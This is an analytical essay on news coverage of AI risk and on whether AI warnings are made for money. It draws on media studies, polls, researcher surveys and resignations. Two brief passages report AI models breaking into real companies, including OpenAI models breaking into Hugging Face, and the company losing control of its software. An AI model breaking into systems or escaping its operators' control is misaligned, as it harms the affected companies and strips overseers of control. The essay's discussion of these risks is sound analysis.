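None of these researchers counted readers. If 3 in every 100 AI articles were about extinction, and each had five times as many readers as an article on any other topic (the same ratio as between *The Guardian*'s worst-case and best-case articles), they would account for about 13% of all the reading (15 ÷ 112). People who complain that they constantly see stories about killer machines may be describing their own reading accurately, even if such stories are rare.

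The charge of fear-mongering therefore fits a small part of what outlets published up to 2024. Most articles that reported harm dealt with AI's existing effects on jobs, privacy, deception or discrimination. Coverage of AI in business may be even more positive. In Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), a hand-coded study of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, 47% were positive and 32% neutral, though such a sample would naturally include few stories about extinction.

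### Practical but shallow

In the best-known assessment of the coverage's depth, Ouchchy and colleagues found that the media's treatment of AI ethics was realistic and practical but "still shallow". They studied 254 articles from 2014 to 2018, about half of them from 2018. For each article, they recorded the tone, the technologies and ethical issues discussed, and any ethical theories used or recommendations made.

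The researchers called the coverage practical because of the issues it discussed, most often prejudice (57 articles), privacy (55), transparency (45) and the effects of AI on jobs and the economy (39). The tone was mostly calm, with 173 articles balanced or neutral, 55 critical and 26 enthusiastic. Even among the 39 articles about jobs, a subject that could easily frighten readers, 33 were balanced.

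They called the coverage shallow partly because only 28 articles mentioned an ethical theory or set of principles. Eight referred to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Seven referred to Asimov's laws of robotics and five to the Hippocratic Oath.

The recommendations were also vague. Most articles made at least one, but it often had little to do with the problem. Although 57 articles raised prejudice, the researchers found only three recommendations for dealing with it in AI systems. The most common advice was to develop ethical guidelines or hold a public debate. In 2014, for example, the *Financial Times* asked whether a driverless car should swerve into pedestrians to avoid a lorry, and recommended settling such questions "preferably in a public discussion".

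The mismatch between problems and advice is good evidence of shallowness, because methods of testing software for bias existed by 2018 and a reporter could have described one. The count of ethical theories is weaker evidence, because a reporter can explain clearly why a hiring program rejects women without mentioning a theory, and mentioning one doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. The researchers also concluded that the writers knew too little about AI or ethics, but they inferred this from the articles without interviewing the writers, who may have known more than their editors had room for. One of the researchers, Veljko Dubljević, told NC State (2020) that journalists might benefit from consulting both AI experts and ethicists.

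*Examining media coverage of ethical dimensions of advanced algorithmic technology* (2026), by Vilchez and colleagues in *Public Understanding of Science*, supports calling the coverage "practical". They found that articles from 2015 to 2020 on the ethics of AI and data science concentrated on industry and on short-term problems such as biased algorithms, privacy and economic effects. The articles usually balanced good and bad outcomes and described realistic futures.

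The agreement between the studies counts for less because their periods overlap by four years and their samples may contain some of the same articles. An article can also be balanced but shallow. Both samples end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether reporters explain AI ethics better now that many more of them write about AI.

### Who gets a voice

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford University, found that business voices dominated the British debate about AI. Its researchers called for a wider range of voices. Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, cites a similar Canadian finding that "very few critical voices are heard in legacy media".

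Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, tested whether business still led. They searched one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland for articles on AI from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven coders read 1,588 articles that took some angle on AI and noted who had expressed each frame they found.

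Journalists expressed 62.6% of the frames, business people 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Politicians expressed 3.2%, and campaign groups and ordinary citizens less. Of the frames that didn't come from journalists, about 36% came from business and about 31% from science. Industry was still prominent but no longer led by much, at least in these eight newspapers. The method differs from the one used in 2018, so the comparison can't show how much has changed.

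If journalists supply most of the interpretation, their sources can't be responsible for all the alarm or hype. The University of Manchester study similarly describes journalists as actors in the stories they tell.

Zai and colleagues then had software analyse the articles, and its results were very different from the human coders'. It counted politicians as the most frequent speakers, at 32.8%. The software looked for people who were the subject of a sentence, so a minister who visited a laboratory could count as a speaker without expressing any view of AI. It also found mostly negative views of AI's usefulness and economic effects, where the human coders had found mostly positive ones. The researchers attribute this to the software's poor handling of context. GPT-4o, which sorted the harms for the 27-country study, is much more capable, but this result is a good reason to check any such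 program against human coders.

However, ethics was the least common of the six frames under both methods. This result and the articles on medical AI suggest that ethical discussion was rare in AI coverage as a whole and common only in samples that researchers had selected for it.

Tone varied widely with the choice of sources. In the study of three American newspapers, 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were mainly about benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted no such person. Some of this difference comes from the subject, since a reporter covering a launch will naturally quote the company and describe what the product is for. Still, 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake gave more prominence to drawbacks, usually because the reporter added their own criticism.

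Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, and 56% of those articles were mainly about costs. Activists appeared in only eight, seven of which were mainly about costs. Well before Jacob Coxon resigned, then, former employees were a more common source in critical stories than activists were.

Academics can assess companies' claims and explain the technology, as the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* points out, but they aren't necessarily independent. Vicsek and colleagues found that many of the researchers in the articles they studied were describing systems they were building themselves, and warn readers to consider whether a source hopes to attract funding. In their sample, having a stake in a product was associated with favourable coverage, the opposite of what one would expect if people with something to gain mostly supplied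 newspapers with fears.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

Andrew Ng and other critics argue that alarm about AI distracts from the present harms of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this alarm distracts the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

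Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

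The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This modest effect supports one part of the charge of fear-mongering, that frightening stories can frighten people.

Headlines about catastrophe didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. Participants in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

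In the second experiment, however, headlines about catastrophe lowered people's rating of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was also not a clear effect.

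Fabrizio Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments support this as far as readers' worries go. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, because each participant read five headlines and answered immediately.

These studies also don't test another complaint, that stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. A newspaper has limited space and a parliament has limited time, so a story about extinction can displace one about faulty hospital software even if readers could worry about both. Karl Bode's strongest objection to the coverage of Coxon was about what reporters left out. To test for displacement, researchers would have to count articles about present harms before and after a burst of extinction stories.

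In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raises concern more effectively than talk of extinction. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine how quickly AI might improve. Several of them work for groups that want the public to press for rules on AI, so the paper is advice to campaigners as well as research.

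### The polls of autumn 2026

The American public was worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

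These polls can't show that coverage of Coxon's resignation caused the concern. A single poll provides no earlier figure for comparison. Even if the figure for the same question had risen from 60% in August to 70% in October, news coverage would be only one possible reason. In the same months, AI models broke into real companies, employers announced layoffs that they attributed to AI, and people argued about data centres and electricity bills. Many people also read Coxon's posts directly on X rather than through news coverage.

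Public worry may also lead to more worrying coverage, because editors can see which stories people read. According to Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in North America and Europe are more nervous about AI than people in Asia and Latin America. North American coverage is also more cautionary. The coverage may have made people nervous, or reporters may share their readers' worries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a similar link between news framing and public opinion in Europe, but that link also doesn't establish whether the coverage shaped opinion.

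The wording of a poll question can also hide differences between respondents. A translator who has lost work and a philosopher who fears extinction can both say that AI is developing too fast. The category "somewhat or very concerned" combines people who are deeply worried with people who had hardly thought about the subject before being polled.

Interviewing the same people several times and recording what they read in between would give better evidence. If two people began with the same level of concern and only one followed the story, a later difference between them would be stronger evidence than any single poll. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because people choose what to read. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the reading at random, but it is much less realistic.

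### The missing study of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no content analysis seems to have covered the months after Coxon's resignation. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for clients, draws on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets, but its sample ends in June. *The Many Morals of AI* came out in October, too early to cover the whole autumn.

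The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that continues into December and collects news reports of incidents in which AI caused or could have caused harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups these incidents into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. On the monitor's website, the OECD says incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests other AI news has grown faster. The monitor counts events, so it can't show whether reporters described them calmly.

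The evidence on September's coverage is mostly opinion. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column published eleven days after the resignation, accuses the American broadcast networks of embracing "panic" and singles out presenters such as David Muir and Savannah Guthrie. It may be right about the programmes it mentions, but picking the most alarming broadcasts can't show what the others were like. Linehan's milder complaint that the coverage left people short on answers is also an impression.

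Both complaints are easy to test. Researchers could collect every AI story from a fixed list of newspapers and news programmes from August to October 2026 and compare them with stories from the same months of 2025. To test for alarm, coders would record whether each story mentioned extinction and how prominently. To test for shallowness, they would check whether each story that gave a probability of disaster also specified the event, the date by which it would happen, how the person had arrived at the number and who disagreed.

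## Are warnings made for money?

A content analysis can show that a story is alarming, but not why the person quoted in it raised the alarm. Critics who say that researchers and companies warn about AI for money usually make four claims at once:

1. People who warn about AI benefit from the coverage.
2. They expect to benefit.
3. They warn because they expect to benefit.
4. Their warnings are therefore false.

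Each claim needs its own evidence, as the history of the tobacco industry shows. For decades cigarette companies told smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer. Their sales showed that they benefited from the doubt. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, containing the words "Doubt is our product", showed that the company spread doubt because it expected to benefit. Long before the public could read the memo, doctors had compared smokers with non-smokers and established that cigarettes cause cancer, which neither the sales nor the memo could show.

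It is fairly easy to show that some people who warned about AI benefited, because grants and share sales leave records. To show that they expected to benefit, a critic needs something they wrote beforehand, such as a plan or an email. To show that they warned for that reason, a critic needs evidence that they would otherwise have kept quiet, for instance that they started warning only after someone offered to pay. None of this evidence would show whether AI is dangerous.

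A bad motive makes a warning less informative. Suppose 20 of every 100 roofs in a town leak. An honest roofer spots 18 of those 20 leaks and wrongly reports a leak in 8 of the 80 sound roofs. If he says that your roof leaks, the chance that it does is 18 in 26, or about 69%. Another roofer wants the work and tells everybody that their roof leaks. You learn nothing from his warning, so the chance stays at 20% rather than falling to zero, and you would still want somebody to look at the roof.

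### What the charge predicts

Outsiders can rarely see people's motives, but they can work out how a given motive would affect behavior. If people warned about AI for money, they would probably sound calmer in an anonymous survey, where a frightening answer earns them nothing. Researchers with no stake in the subject would probably be less worried than those with one. And people would probably soften their warnings or fall silent when speaking out threatened their income. People who believe their warnings would probably say much the same thing in all three situations.

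These tests aren't perfect. A safety researcher might exaggerate even in an anonymous survey, because an alarming average answer could bring money to the whole field. People with nothing to gain may also repeat what they have heard from people who do have something to gain.

### Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part in the survey, or 15% of those with working addresses. Most could claim $50 whatever they answered. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

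The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also estimated the chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
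| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Many ordinary AI researchers therefore take the danger seriously even when they answer anonymously.

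The numbers are rough. The median estimate for AI destroying or disempowering humanity through a loss of human control was twice the median for AI doing so in any way, although the first can't be more likely than the second. AI Impacts also acknowledges in its *FAQ* that many respondents may have been thinking of something other than extinction. A headline about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates their answers, since people could survive and still lose all say over their future.

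Comparing the survey's rounds gives better evidence about motives. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed the open letters, and investors put billions of dollars into AI companies. If money and publicity led researchers to exaggerate the risk, their estimates should have risen. But the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed.

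Some researchers thought the survey was slanted. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had received one of the 2015 safety grants, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

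According to AI Impacts' records, another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Even if all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, about 49% of the combined group would still have put it at 5% or more. But more than 15,000 people never opened the survey, and their views are unknown.

People worried about extinction also funded the survey, which found that others shared their concern. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) name the funders as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please anyone because money for such work is easy to find, and that much of the funding went on the $50 payments, which were meant to draw in people who would otherwise have ignored the email. It has also published the anonymised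 answers, so critics can redo the analysis.

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked a different question: what one thing about AI worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all ranked higher. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses analysed amount to about 4% of the people emailed.

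O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to a debate dominated by "a few powerful voices", but it doesn't contradict the earlier survey. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. A reporter who had read only one of the surveys could write that most AI researchers see a real chance of disaster, or that hardly any of them worry much about it, depending on which survey it was.

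Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of those surveyed by AI Impacts said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly, and 38% if it progressed faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The questions differ, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved.

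IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on another study from 2026, in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists, some of whom would have less work if AI were harmless, so the study is a poorer test of whether warnings are made for money than a survey of ordinary AI researchers.

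### People with little to gain

AI Impacts asked its respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Some answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and money can hardly explain that, since they had not built careers on the danger. But their estimate is weak evidence that 5% is right, because someone who has barely considered a question may pick a small round figure or one they read somewhere.

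Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues summarise a 2022 forecasting study that fits the charge better. Several groups estimated how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The specialists, whose jobs depend on the danger, gave about twelve times the estimate of the superforecasters, who have no obvious stake in it.

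This result could have arisen because the specialists were exaggerating for money, because people who find the danger likely choose to study it, or because studying it had taught the specialists something the others didn't know. Only 15 specialists took part, and the plausible range for their median ran from about 2% to 14%.

### When a warning costs money

Employees of AI companies usually own shares in their employers, so they could lose money if the industry slowed. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

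The signatories took less of a risk than it may seem. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case the world ever needed them, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also keep the leading companies ahead. And the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules, so the signatories could expect to wait a long time for anything that would hurt them.

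OpenAI did pause parts of its work on new frontier models that summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause set its work back, but a company that has just lost control of its own software has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, whatever it believes about the risk of extinction.

Individual cases are clearer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after reporters exposed it, so he kept the shares. The following year he became well known for co-writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill everyone. He gained from warning in the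 end, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

Foundations have also funded warnings about present harms. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. A year later she opened her own research institute with $3.7 million from foundations. A critic who considered only this funding, and not the lost job, might conclude that criticism of AI pays well.

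Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence than people often think, because he was 75 and said it was time to retire. Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic but kept some in OpenAI.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade and warning that the AI laboratories couldn't keep their secrets from China. He then started an investment fund to bet on his forecast, and a year later it was managing more than $1.5 billion. If warnings about AI can be a business plan, his are an example. But he also has a reason to believe what he says, because the fund loses money if he is wrong.

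Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and then spent years warning about losing control of AI, joined the company's board and its safety committee in September 2026, Axios reported. His warnings probably helped him get the seat, but someone who believed them would also want it, because it offers a chance to do something about the danger.

These stories can't show how common either outcome is, because researchers who resign in protest make the news and those who keep quiet to protect a salary don't, though the quiet ones may matter more. Employees who stayed at AI companies asked for tools that might one day slow development, whereas Coxon, who had left, raised the possibility of a ban. He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If that is typical, a stake in an AI company makes people's public warnings milder, contrary to the charge that they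 exaggerate the danger for money.

### The size of the incentives

Foundations and individual donors gave a little over $100 million to AI safety research in 2024, according to rough estimates, and more than half of it came from Open Philanthropy. That total leaves out government institutes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Corporate investment in AI came to about $252 billion in the same year, according to Stanford University's AI Index. This includes private investment, takeovers, minority stakes and share offerings, but not most of what Google, Microsoft and other large companies spend on their own data centres.

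In 2024, investors put about 2,000 dollars into AI for every dollar that donors gave to safety research. Both sums have grown since then, but even ten times as much safety funding would be less than 1% of the 2024 investment.

The comparison most weakens the claim that scientists warn about AI to get rich. People who can do safety research can usually do other AI research for much better pay. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One bonus of that size is about as much as all the donors together gave to safety research in a year.

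But the totals don't show what tempts a particular person. A researcher at a small non-profit may depend on one foundation for their whole salary and have no offer from Meta. The comparison also doesn't clear company executives of a financial motive, because they are after the $252 billion, according to the argument that fear works as a sales pitch.

### People who reassure

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger and wrote that AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would be worth less if governments acted on the experts' warnings. By his own standard, readers should also discount his views, along with those of Jensen Huang, who sells AI chips, and Andrew Ng, whose fund builds AI companies.

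People who reassure the public about AI have the money to make themselves heard. Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen's firm supports, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Donors gave about that much to safety research in all of 2024.

The anonymous surveys also help test whether reassurance is sincere. In the University College London survey, researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They gained nothing by giving that answer anonymously, so most of them presumably meant it. If companies were using their staff to spread fear, one would hardly expect the staff to be less worried than others in an anonymous survey. They may know the technology better, or have taken the job because they were not worried, or have stopped worrying after they took it.

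Some people who offer reassurance about AI have no AI company to protect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did. They have written a book about AI hype and presumably want it to sell, but they would lose little if governments regulated OpenAI. Their argument and Hinton's are both worth answering on the merits.

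### How honest people can produce a slanted debate

Money could shape the debate without changing what anyone says, because funders, companies and editors can choose among people who may all be sincere. A foundation that fears extinction looks for researchers who share its fear and pays them to work on it. A company promotes scientists who believe in its product. An editor who needs a guest at short notice calls someone with a clear message.

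Fellowships and television programmes that want an alarmed expert have many to choose from, as do companies and programmes that want a calm one. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, one respondent in ten, or about 270 people, gave an outcome on the scale of human extinction at least a 25% chance. Some 42%, or more than a thousand people, put the chance below 5%.

A survey's result can depend heavily on who answers it, even when everyone is sincere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University in which the audience at an event about extinction answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but the most likely reason for much of the gap is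 that such events attract people who are already worried, though nobody pays them to be.

Editors make such choices openly. Two days after Coxon resigned, the news site Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of warnings from nine AI experts. All nine may have been sincere, but another editor could have found nine experts to call the idea of an AI apocalypse absurd. Readers of either list would have learned little about what most researchers think.

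What people said before they were paid can help show whether funders chose people who were already worried or whether people invented warnings for money. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the early 2000s, when there was very little money in it. A scientist who had always thought AI harmless and began warning about it soon after receiving a grant would be much better evidence for the charge, but critics have not produced many such examples.

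Selection continues after people are hired. A safety researcher who comes to doubt the danger may not get another grant, and a company scientist who becomes frightened may resign, as Coxon did. Each group then grows more uniform without anyone lying. People also find it easier to believe things that suit their employer, so money may affect some sincere opinions.

A programme that invites one frightened guest and one who isn't leaves out the researchers in between. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore expected AI to turn out well and also saw a serious chance of disaster.
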